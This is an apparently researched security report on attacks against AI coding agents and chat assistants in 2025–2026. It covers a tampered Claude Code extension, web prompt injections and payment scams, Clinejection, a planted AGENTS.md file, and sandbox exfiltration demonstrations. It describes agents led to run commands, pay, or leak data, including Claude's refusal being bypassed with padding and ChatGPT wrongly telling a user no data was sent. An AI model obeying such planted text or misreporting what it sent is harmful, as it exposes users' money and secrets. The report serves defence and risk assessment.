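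The malicious code ran as part of the editor, so Claude Code's approval prompts and command sandbox would not have stopped it. The Claude model played no part in the attack.

### Why the remote access mostly failed

The attackers' key works only on a computer running an SSH service. Turning on the service requires administrator rights, which extensions don't have on most Windows and Mac computers. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, this step would have failed on most machines.

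The attackers also made a mistake on Macs. Their script was meant to turn on Remote Login, Apple's name for the SSH service, if a check showed it was off. Without administrator rights, the check returned an error, so the script skipped that step.

Neither obstacle protected a developer who had already turned on Remote Login, perhaps to reach a desktop computer from a laptop. Phorion also warned that the planted key would start to work if a victim turned on Remote Login later. The connection back to the attackers stopped working after Cursor persuaded a cloud provider to shut down their server. But the key would still be on the victim's computer, and uninstalling the extension doesn't remove it.

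### Whether Open VSX was affected

Microsoft restricts its extension marketplace to Microsoft products. Cursor, Windsurf and other editors based on VS Code therefore rely on Open VSX, an open marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Phorion said it had found the malicious version on Open VSX. If so, users of those editors would have been at risk too.

Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputed this on 30 October, and Cursor's later account supports him. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attackers changed only the copies in Cursor's cache, so the attack did not compromise Open VSX or Anthropic's real extension. Cursor had little reason to clear Open VSX falsely, since that left all the blame on its own marketplace. Microsoft said its marketplace and the npm version of Claude Code were also unaffected.

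### How an inventory picks out victims

The extension reached everyone who requested those versions during the 11 hours, so the attackers didn't need to know anything about them in advance. Afterwards, the attackers could use the list of variable names to decide whose computers to explore.

This gets around the difficulty Herley described, in which a targeted attacker can't tell from outside who is worth the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exploring one computer by hand takes $40 worth of an attacker's time, and that 10 of the 5,000 computers each contain something worth $2,000 to him. Exploring all of them would cost $200,000 and bring in $20,000. If the list of names lets him narrow the search to 100 computers that include those 10, he spends $4,000 and profits $16,000.

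The names are informative because programs expect particular ones. A variable called AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY almost certainly contains a key to an Amazon cloud account. A work email address identifies the employer, and the name of the working folder may identify a project or client. The table shows how an attacker might read the reports from four hypothetical developers:

| Developer | What the attacker would see | Worth individual effort? |
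|---|---|---|
| Student with a hobby project | A personal email address and one AI key | Probably not |
| Freelancer | A database password, in a folder named after a client | Perhaps, if the client is valuable |
| Employee with cloud access | A company email address and AWS keys | Yes |
| Maintainer of a popular package | An npm token and an email address that also appears in the package's public history | Yes, because the package reaches many others |

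The employee and the maintainer are worth attacking because their credentials give access to other systems. In the Nx case, an employee's GitHub token led to control of the employer's cloud account. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, makes the same point about developers whose machines connect to live systems with sensitive data.

Other criminals already sort their victims automatically. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* describes a campaign from 9 to 19 November 2026 in which AI agents looked for vulnerable servers, stole credentials, tested them and ranked them by estimated black-market value. The stolen credentials included 166 for GitHub, GitLab and npm, about 0.3% of the total, which a person reading through all 50,000 could easily miss.

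No published report appears to confirm that the attackers logged in to any victim's computer through the Claude Code extension. Such logins would be hard to confirm because the evidence would be in the logs of individual laptops. Phorion suggests looking for logins that used the planted key. There were probably few, if any, because of a bug, missing administrator rights and a server that soon went offline. But the attackers may still have the list and could use its email addresses to send convincing phishing messages to the people with the most valuable credentials.

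### The stored session records

The copied session records were a separate exposure that affected different people. According to TecnoAndroid, Cursor says the records came from fewer than 0.05% of its users, and the exposed credentials from fewer than 0.01% of its customers. Cursor excludes anyone who had turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that limits what the company keeps.

When a coding agent reads a file or runs a command, the result usually becomes part of the session record, along with the user's messages. The record can include source code, error messages, customers' details from a database, and passwords or keys from a settings file, even if the developer never pasted them into the chat.

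For most of these people, the likely harm is small, and nobody appears to have reported a customer's loss from the session records. Exposing a working credential or anything that belongs to a client is more serious. Cursor and the users of its marketplace suffered the worst known harm, because the attackers found a way into the company's tools.

Notion's users were similarly exposed. The attackers copied transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant from less than 1% of its workspaces. Most transcripts had no direct link to a particular account, which makes an embarrassing question much less risky for the person who asked it. But the transcripts contained whatever users had typed, including any passwords or keys.

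The break-in at Fireworks also hurt people who may never have used an AI tool. Inc. Russia reports that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. That is about thirty times the number of people who could have received the tampered extension. Unlike a developer's key, a date of birth can't be replaced, and none of the safeguards below would have helped the drivers.

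### Checking the publisher and delaying updates

Checking who published an extension, the usual advice for avoiding fakes, might have helped a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes how he installed an imitation of a popular extension from Open VSX, which led to an infostealer. A later imitation was harder to spot this way because its publisher name matched the real one except for a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l".

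In October 2026 the attackers changed the file behind the extension's real listing. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," as Sharma put it, and reading reviews or counting downloads wouldn't have helped either. If the editor had required a valid signature from Anthropic on each download, it could have rejected the altered file, but users can't add that check themselves.

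Waiting a day before updating would have worked much better, because it would have avoided the whole 11 hours. The release delay that protects against malicious npm packages doesn't cover editor extensions, but users of VS Code and editors based on it can turn off automatic extension updates. This takes a minute or two, and updating by hand takes a few minutes every week or two. Thoughtworks recommends a short review period, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. A hobbyist can do much the same by updating weekly, and sooner when a serious flaw makes the news.

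Someone who can write directly to a marketplace's cache could also replace older versions, as TeamPCP did with Trivy. Updating late still helps, because it means downloading less often and somebody else will probably notice the tampering first.

Most victims were also protected, without having to think about it, because they ran the editor without administrator rights. Leaving SSH off unless it is needed also takes little effort. An employer can also monitor laptops for new SSH keys, which Sharma says should expose an extension like this within seconds. Few individuals have software that does this.

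### Privacy settings and secrets in sessions

Privacy Mode was the most effective protection for session records. According to the *Cursor* entry in Slack's app directory, neither Cursor nor third parties retain data when Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may store limited usage and code data to improve its product. Turning it on takes a few clicks, and the main drawback is that Cursor learns less from the user's work. Privacy Mode is therefore worthwhile even for someone with little sensitive data, and close to essential for a freelancer working on a client's code.

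The setting did not protect users from the tampered extension, which ran on their own computers. It probably wouldn't protect a key emailed to Cursor's support staff either. Support staff rarely need a customer's key, so it is best to delete it from a message or screenshot before sending.

Keeping secrets out of sessions altogether is harder, because the agent may read a settings file while looking for something else. A developer can reduce the harm by giving the project test credentials that open only a test database and an AI key with a low spending limit, and by keeping the live credentials on the server that needs them. This might take the freelance developer half an hour per project, and it would also restrict what an attacker could reach through the extension.

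### Replacing credentials afterwards

Rotating a credential means replacing it and cancelling the old one. How urgent this is depends on what leaked. Someone whose working key was in a copied session should cancel it immediately, because deleting the session leaves the key active.

Victims may have a little time to respond after their AI keys are stolen. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports on two companies whose keys leaked in other attacks that autumn. Wiz found that thieves tested each key within 30 minutes, with a single request. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and after seven days in the other, with about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. At list prices, the requests would have cost more than $100,000 in total.

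An owner who replaced the key on the first or second day would have avoided nearly all of this. In the first case, the thieves sent between 14 and 120 requests a day while they waited, which an owner who rarely used the key might notice on the usage page. But two cases are too few to rely on, and thieves have explored stolen cloud accounts within 24 hours, so cloud credentials should be replaced first.

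The decision is less obvious for people who received the tampered extension, since it sent only the names of their credentials. Cursor advises them to isolate the computer, consider rebuilding it and replace every credential it could reach. It recommends replacing the credentials from a different, trusted machine, because an intruder who still had access to the first one could copy the new credentials too.

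Suppose the freelance developer installed the extension on a Mac with Remote Login off. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone got in anyway and a break-in would cost her $5,000 (both figures are invented), complete protection is worth $5, or ten minutes of her time at $30 an hour. That is enough to remove the planted key with the clean-up script Cursor published, and perhaps to replace her most valuable credential. An eight-hour full rebuild would cost her $240, so it would be worth it only if the chance of a break-in were at least about 1 in 20, which it could easily be if Remote Login was on.

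If her laptop held the password to a client's live database, she should replace it whatever the odds, since the client would bear most of the loss. She should also check what else the old password could have opened. Cursor replaced the credentials it knew the attackers had, but according to TecnoAndroid, the attackers had already used them to get another.

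## Hidden instructions on web pages, measured in 2026

Prompt injection depends on fooling an AI model, unlike the theft of OpenCode's keys and the tampering with the Claude Code extension. Most of the well-known examples came from researchers testing products, but in 2026 several teams searched the web for injections that other people had already planted.

### What two large searches found

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They drew up 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles about the subject. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two services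 that catalogue computers connected to the internet, to collect more examples.

They confirmed 15,387 injections. The 12,075 from Common Crawl were on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The table shows the main purposes, and some injections had more than one.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce rubbish | 8,469 |
| Stop reuse of personal details or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
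| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a site, product or person | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 |
| Reveal hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

Site owners wrote 78% of the injections, often to keep AI companies' crawlers from copying their pages. Only 1.4% came from comments on other people's sites. About 87% were invisible to human visitors, so looking at a page before sending an agent there would miss most of them.

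Theft was the rarest purpose. Of the 13 injections in the last row, nine were attempts to get the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and four were attempts to get secrets. Leaking the system prompt doesn't harm the user. The harmful commands are a bigger worry for someone with a coding agent, because a few of them would delete every file on the computer.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It searched monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for known phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent and had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to get a business recommended over its rivals, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

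Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or wipe the reader's computer. They were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google didn't publish the count, so the rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. At that pace the number would triple in a year, which would bring the four secret-stealing injections that Khodayari and colleagues found to only twelve.

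### What the searches missed

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, which excludes most social media. It also has no email, shared documents or calendar invitations, which are the main ways a stranger can get text to a personal agent. An injected web page only works if an agent visits it, whereas an attacker can email anyone whose address he has. Criminals already send phishing emails in bulk, so if injected emails became profitable, they could quickly send huge numbers of them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of injected emails.

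Phrase searches also work best on clumsy attacks. Khodayari and colleagues call their total a lower bound, because they could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. A site can also show the malicious text only to certain AI agents and serve Common Crawl a harmless page.

A newer count, from August 2026, found a danger that a phrase search would miss. Many websites now publish llms.txt files to help AI agents read them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 8,265 of these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. On 120 domains, about 2%, the files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered.

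The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that would contact them when installed. Within an hour, a package contacted them from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Nobody had written a malicious instruction, but a criminal who registered the names first could have run code inside those companies.

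### Pages that try to make agents pay

Unit 42, the research team that found malicious skills on ClawHub, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. It describes pages with injected instructions to donate, subscribe to a paid plan, buy a pair of running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Another page advertised dubious "military glasses" and contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

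Unit 42 rated each case by what the attacker wanted, because it had little way of seeing which attempts worked. So an instruction to send $5,000 counts as high severity even if no agent obeyed it. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which hidden instructions got past an advertising checker in actual use.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the summer of 2026, examines one payment scam more closely. A fake documentation page for a Python library appeared high in search results. Text hidden off the edge of the screen claimed that a $3 licence would fix an error, and gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. Zscaler traced similar pages to the same attacker, including one on the same site as the running shoe page that Unit 42 reported. The two reports therefore partly describe the same person or group, and adding their cases together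 would overstate the number of attackers.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it on 26 models using no real money. Four paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models judged it genuine in some conditions, but none did when given the real site for comparison.

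The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they probably had another source. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker may have asked for so little to stay under fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. If so, some victims might never notice the charge.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the same Zscaler research as "resulting in financial losses". An AI wrote that summary, and Zscaler's own account doesn't report that any victim lost money.

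Someone whose agent can spend money can require approval for each purchase. This takes far less attention than approving every command, because most people's agents buy things much less often than they run commands.

### Clinejection

Cline is a popular AI coding tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), its developers set up Claude on 21 December 2025 to respond to new issues on their GitHub project, where anyone with an account can report a bug. The title of each issue went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands.

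In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could write a GitHub issue title that got Claude to run commands, and from there reach the system that publishes Cline's releases. He published the flaw on 9 February 2026 after getting no response from Cline. On 17 February, somebody used a stolen npm token to release a tampered version of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an injection in a GitHub issue's title.

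The tampered version was available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Fewer people probably downloaded it, since repeat installs and automated build systems also count as downloads.

Each installation also put OpenClaw on the computer without the user's permission. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and none of these accounts describes anyone losing money or data. If each of the 4,000 downloads took 15 minutes to clean up, the total would be 1,000 hours, worth $30,000 at $30 an hour. With the same access, an attacker could have installed an infostealer instead and done far more damage.

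The flaw resembles the one at Nx in August 2025, where the title of a proposed change was inserted into a shell command. Programmers can fix this completely by making the shell treat the title as plain text. Language models have no equivalent setting, so the dependable fix is to stop an agent that reads strangers' posts from running commands or accessing anything important.

Cline's users couldn't have made that change. For them, this was an ordinary supply-chain attack, and it made no difference how well their own agents resisted injection. Waiting a day before installing new versions would have protected them.

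### The file in the Downloads folder

In the other case, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, stopped a customer's coding agent just before it installed a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Developers put files with this name in a project to tell coding agents how to work on it, and OpenAI's Codex reads them automatically.

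Nobody knew how the file got into the Downloads folder, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a compromised website saved it through the browser. A website can do this without the user clicking anything. Operating systems ask before running a downloaded program, but they don't check text files, because opening one is normally harmless.

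Forever published its findings on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). When Forever's researchers opened Codex in a folder containing the malicious instruction file and gave it any task, it followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most of the tests used a harmless program in place of the malware. It helped that the file was long and dull, like real engineering guidelines, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Codex also changed its settings for the whole computer, so every later session would have run the attacker's command.

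Claude Code was harder to exploit. The researchers had to write a different file, meant to redirect the agent's traffic through their own server and reveal the user's login token. That worked about half the time. In about a fifth of the tests, they could also run commands in the same session.

The customer lost nothing, because Forever's software blocked the installation. One blocked attempt can't show how common the attack is, and Forever has a product to sell. Its data on habits is more useful. Half of its customers at least sometimes start an agent in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. These customers may use agents more than most people do, but someone who has just downloaded six bank statements might well open an agent there and ask it to put them in a spreadsheet.

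The user can avoid this in a few seconds by moving the statements to a new folder and starting the agent there. Forever also advises checking Downloads and any project copied from the internet for instruction files the user didn't write, and leaving approvals and the sandbox on. Someone who finds a suspicious file should assume that the login token has leaked and replace it.

The danger will probably persist because, according to the researchers, Codex is working as intended. It is supposed to follow instruction files in folders the user has trusted, and Downloads becomes a trusted folder once the user has worked there.

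### Laboratory success rates

Forever's results look alarming beside the web searches, and so do those of Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Takedown*. They examined the code of eight widely used coding agents and the messages the agents exchanged with their models, and found 15 security problems. By combining these problems, they could run any command in five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on the computer in four. Neither attack needed the user's approval.

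Khodayari and colleagues got much lower figures when they tested real injections from the web. They had 13 models summarise 100 injected pages, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Test | What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 100 injections from real pages, during a summary | Commercial closed models obeyed in 0.6% of runs; small open models given plain text, 8% |
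| Zscaler | One real payment scam, against 26 models with a payment tool | 4 models paid |
| Lee and colleagues | Attacks designed for each of eight coding agents | Any command in 5 agents, data theft in 4 |
| Forever | The file found in the Downloads folder, against Codex; a different file that the researchers wrote, against Claude Code | Codex over 90%, Claude Code about 50% |

The most successful attacks were ones that skilled people had designed or selected for a particular agent. Most injections on the web are short and aim at any machine that reads them. The tests also measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted products with a flaw, so "four of eight" is not a 50% success rate per attempt. They also let some attackers control files in the victim's project, which they admit is a strong assumption. Khodayari and colleagues checked only what the models wrote, and a model that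 wrote a few random numbers on request might still have refused to send a password.

The low rate for closed models doesn't apply to everyone. A hobbyist may run a small open model on her own computer to keep her data private. Simple tools often convert web pages to plain text before passing them to a model, which removes the clues that a sentence was hidden from human readers. Her set-up resembles the combination that followed hidden instructions 8% of the time.

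### Why few people get hurt when the attacks work

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack succeeds once the agent has read the malicious text. Outside the laboratory, someone can lose something only if the agent encounters that text, has access to something valuable, and has a way to send it out.

Suppose the freelance developer's agent opens 10,000 web pages a year. If these were a random sample of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched, the agent would have about an 8% chance of encountering at least one injection, and about a 1 in 30,000 chance of encountering one of the four written to obtain secrets. If it obeyed 90% of the time, the developer's yearly chance of losing a secret would be about 1 in 33,000. If it obeyed 0.6% of the time, her chance would be 1 in 5 million.

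Ten million people like her would then suffer about 300 thefts a year at the higher rate and about two at the lower one. Even 300 could easily go unnoticed, because a developer whose API key is stolen usually can't tell whether the thief got it through a web page, a package or a service like OpenCode.

The true figure could be well above or below this, because agents don't open pages at random. They tend to visit popular sites, where Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections. But criminals try to push their pages up the search results, as Zscaler's scammer did, and both searches for injections missed well-disguised text. If an attack cost her $1,700, as much as the worst individual OpenCode bill, removing a 1 in 33,000 risk would be worth about 5 cents a year to her, or six seconds of her time. If the risk were a hundred times higher, removing it would be worth about $5 a year, or ten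 minutes.

### Whether any ordinary user has lost anything

No published report up to December 2026 appears to confirm that an ordinary person lost money, data or an account because their agent obeyed a hidden instruction. Several cases come close:

- In July 2025 someone slipped an instruction to wipe users' files and cloud resources into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant, Q. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that the tampered extension reportedly didn't work, and that Amazon said no customer resources were affected.
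- The strongest candidate is the April 2026 incident in which Field Effect found Atomic Stealer running through a Claude Code session in Cursor. FixVibeCode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* blames the configuration of a project that the developer had copied, and claims that credentials left the machine within two minutes. That would make it a true injection with a real victim. But the site is retelling another company's investigation, and Field Effect's account suggests that someone tricked the user. Neither describes what the thief did with the credentials.
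- One person claims that Claude supplied a link to malware while helping to install a transcription app. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack* notes that nobody had independently verified the story. Even if it is true, Claude may simply have recommended a bad link.

METR's $600,000 loss doesn't count either, because the thief asked an exposed agent for its key directly instead of hiding instructions in a document.

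A lack of reports is weaker evidence that attacks are rare here than it would be for ransomware, whose victims always know they were attacked. Security companies mostly investigate breaches at businesses that pay them, and a hobbyist has little to report after a $3 charge or a stolen session token. Large losses would be harder to miss, so if injections had been emptying many people's cryptocurrency wallets, some victims would probably have traced the cause by now.

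### Low risk, or a method that criminals don't yet need

One reading of these numbers is that injection is a minor danger that researchers have exaggerated. Theft attempts on the web are extremely rare and mostly amateurish, current commercial models usually ignore them, and there are no known victims.

The other reading is that criminals haven't bothered because older methods pay better. In the payment scam, if 4 in 26 visiting agents paid $3, the scammer would make an average of about 46 cents per visit, assuming every agent could pay and had no spending limit. Matching one average theft from a cryptocurrency wallet, at up to $8,900, would take about 19,000 visits.

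Criminals can already rob AI users by fooling them directly. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) mentions shared Claude chats used as bait for an infostealer. Infostealers such as Aoki also copy AI tools' keys and logins from the disk, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent to reveal them.

The evidence better fits the second reading, that the low counts mostly reflect what criminals currently find worthwhile. Agents are not simply hard to fool, since the file in the Downloads folder worked on Codex nine times out of ten. Clinejection shows that someone will use injection when a single success reaches thousands of people, and that attack came within two months of Cline creating the flaw. What criminals find worthwhile can change faster than the web can fill with injected pages. Google expects it to change, because hijacked agents can now do more damage and attackers are automating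 their work.

On this evidence, web injection is still a smaller threat to the freelance developer than stolen packages and leaked keys, which already hurt people like her. Keeping agents out of the Downloads folder and approving payments herself are worth doing now because they take almost no effort. She has more reason to worry if she connects an agent to her mailbox and lets it reply without asking, since the reassuring counts cover only public web pages.

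The rarity of injected pages on the web is even less reassuring for a journalist or the maintainer of a popular package than for an ordinary user. An attacker who wants one particular person's data can write an email for that person's agent to read and revise it until it works.

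## Files taken from a chat assistant's code sandbox in a demonstration

In October 2025 a researcher found that prompt injection could get a private conversation out of Claude through just one address that Anthropic allowed its code to reach. Stealing data this way should be hard when a chat assistant runs code on its provider's server, because the provider decides which addresses the code can reach.

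### What the sandbox holds and where it can connect

Anthropic launched Claude's file creation feature in September 2025. According to Willison, an earlier version ran JavaScript in the user's browser, while the new one gives Claude a container on a server, where it can run commands and programs. Claude can use the container to turn a spreadsheet into a chart or a Word document into slides.

Each session gets its own temporary container with no access to the user's disk, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The container holds files the user uploads, up to 30 MB each, and any files in the user's current project. Claude can also copy anything else it can read into the container, such as messages from the conversation.

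The sandbox has network access by default on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, so that Claude can install software. Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude* lists the approved addresses. They are the main download sites for Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, the archives of the Ubuntu operating system, GitHub, and two of Anthropic's own addresses, including api.anthropic.com, where other companies' programs send their requests to Claude.

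### An upload to somebody else's account

Security researcher Johann Rehberger described the attack in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Developers can upload files to api.anthropic.com, and the files go to the account that owns the API key used. The sandbox allowed any key, so an attacker who got Claude to upload a user's files with the attacker's key would receive them.

In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained Rehberger's instructions. Claude looked up the user's most recent conversation, saved it as a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. The user had not uploaded that conversation, but Claude could find it because it had recently gained the ability to search past chats.

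The attack worked on the first try, but then Claude began refusing, apparently because an API key in plain text looked suspicious. Disguising the key didn't reliably solve this, but mixing in a lot of harmless code did. Rehberger's report is good evidence that the attack was possible, but it gives no success rate, so readers can't infer much about how often it would work.

Rehberger reported the vulnerability to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger objected that a default setting is a security flaw if it lets an attacker take private data. On 30 October Anthropic agreed that such reports are in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. It also said it knew about the risk and that users should stop Claude if they notice anything suspicious, according to Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables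 data leak via prompt*.

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security company Prompt Armor used the same address again in January 2026 to take files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy that rejects any key except the one issued to the session.

Two months later, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) showed that the upload also worked from an ordinary claude.ai session with nothing connected. A link opened Claude with a question already typed in and Luz's instructions beside it in invisible text. By the time he published, Anthropic had fixed the invisible-text flaw but was still working on the remaining issues.

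In late November 2026, api.anthropic.com was still on the approved list for claude.ai. That may be harmless by now if Anthropic checks keys there as it does in Cowork, but it doesn't appear to have said whether it does.

### What the attack could and couldn't take

| Data | Within the attacker's reach? |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded to the chat or stored in the project | Yes |
| Text of the current conversation | Yes |
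| Earlier chats that Claude can search | Yes, and Rehberger took one |
| Mail and documents in connected services | Yes, if the user has connected them |
| Other files on the user's computer | No |
| Passwords saved in the browser | No, unless the user has pasted them into a chat |
| Other customers' sandboxes | No, since each user has separate ones |

This is much less than the Nx malware or Atomic Stealer could take, because both ran on the victim's own machine. The conversation history may still be the most private thing on the list. Luz points out that an attacker could ask Claude to summarise a person's old chats, pick out those on a chosen subject, or decide what looked sensitive. Opening a risky document in a new chat therefore doesn't separate it from the user's earlier chats.

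### When mail or cloud storage is connected

If the assistant is connected to the user's mailbox, anybody can send it hostile text by email. Otherwise, the user has to bring the text into the chat by uploading a document, pasting a prompt or following a link.

In September 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that it called ShadowLeak. Hidden instructions in an email got the tool to collect sensitive information from the user's Gmail and send it to an outside server. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September, and the researchers had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

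A successful attack can also take much more, since a person might have a few dozen conversations with an assistant but a mailbox that goes back ten years. Someone who has linked a whole Google Drive to make one presentation has exposed everything else in that Drive to the attack.

Turning off the sandbox's network access doesn't fully prevent this kind of theft. Anthropic warns that connected MCP services can still communicate when the setting is off. If one of those services can send messages, an attacker may be able to use it to send files out.

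Anthropic is stricter about financial data. Once Claude has used accounts linked to its Personal Finance feature, it may not be able to run code, make Office files or publish anything in that chat. The same help page describes no such restriction for mail or cloud storage. The restriction resembles Meta's suggestion that an agent should lose one ability before it gains another.

### Two ways out of ChatGPT's sandbox

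Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data got out of OpenAI's sandbox even though it blocks all ordinary connections. The data left through DNS, the system that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. When a program looks up a name, the request passes through a chain of servers to one that the name's owner can control. The sandbox still allowed these lookups, so code inside it could put pieces of stolen text into the names it looked up, and an attacker could read them on a server they controlled.

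The researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results and described some symptoms, and the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment went to the researchers' server without warning. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said no, apparently because it assumed the sandbox couldn't send data out.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously.

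In September 2026 Check Point reported another route, through the internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages to ChatGPT's sandboxes. Code in one customer's sandbox could leave notes there that code in another customer's sandbox could read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* compares this to a clipboard shared by all the accounts. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched messages from the victim's connected Gmail and passed them to the attacker's account while answering an ordinary question. OpenAI has shut down the service. Neither TechRadar nor eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) mentions a real victim.

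None of the demonstrations against Claude has a known victim. This is limited evidence that the attacks haven't been used, because Anthropic says the log of a successful injection shows only an authorised request that worked. But the attacks would probably make little money, which suggests that few people have tried them. Luz's attack, for example, could reach strangers through a Google ad that displayed a real claude.com address. Suppose each click cost $1 (an invented figure) and one visitor in 500 had something in their chats that the attacker could sell. The attacker would need to make more than $500 from each of those people to profit, and most chat histories contain nothing that is easy to sell.

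### Network defaults in late 2026

| Assistant and plan | Default network access for code |
|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | On, for the approved addresses |
| Claude Team | Unclear: Anthropic's help page gives both "off" and "on, package managers only" |
| Claude Enterprise | Off for new organisations |
| ChatGPT | No direct connections; packages come through a service inside OpenAI |

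The owner of a Team account should check the setting instead of relying on the help page. The ChatGPT entry is based on Willison's *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (2026) and TechRadar's September report.

Claude also has a web-reading tool that is separate from its sandbox. Anthropic lets this tool open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, so that an attacker can't get Claude to leak secrets by putting them in a web address and opening it. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in this protection in July. Turning off network access for code therefore leaves at least one other possible route for leaking data.

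### Three uploads

How risky a sandbox is depends on the file you upload to it. The table applies threat-model questions to three uploads. The chances and losses it lists are guesses.

| Upload | Likely attacker | Chance in a year | Loss | Setting that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's public dataset | Nobody who wants the data | Close to zero | None from the data itself | The default |
| Small firm's customer list | A thief who takes whatever he can get | 1 in 30,000 | $5,000 | Network off, names removed |
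| Confidential merger document | A rival bidder, or someone who would trade on the news | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | Network off and nothing connected, or no upload |

Suppose a student uploads temperature records from a government website and asks for a chart. Anyone can download the records, so stealing them is pointless. An attacker might still steal her earlier chats, but only if hostile text gets into the conversation, most likely because she pastes it in. Check Point suggests that an attacker could post a prompt that promises to unlock ChatGPT's paid features for free.

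Pasted prompts are dangerous because the model treats them as the user's own instructions. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. The student can write her own prompts and leave the network on, so that Claude can install a mapping library if she needs one.

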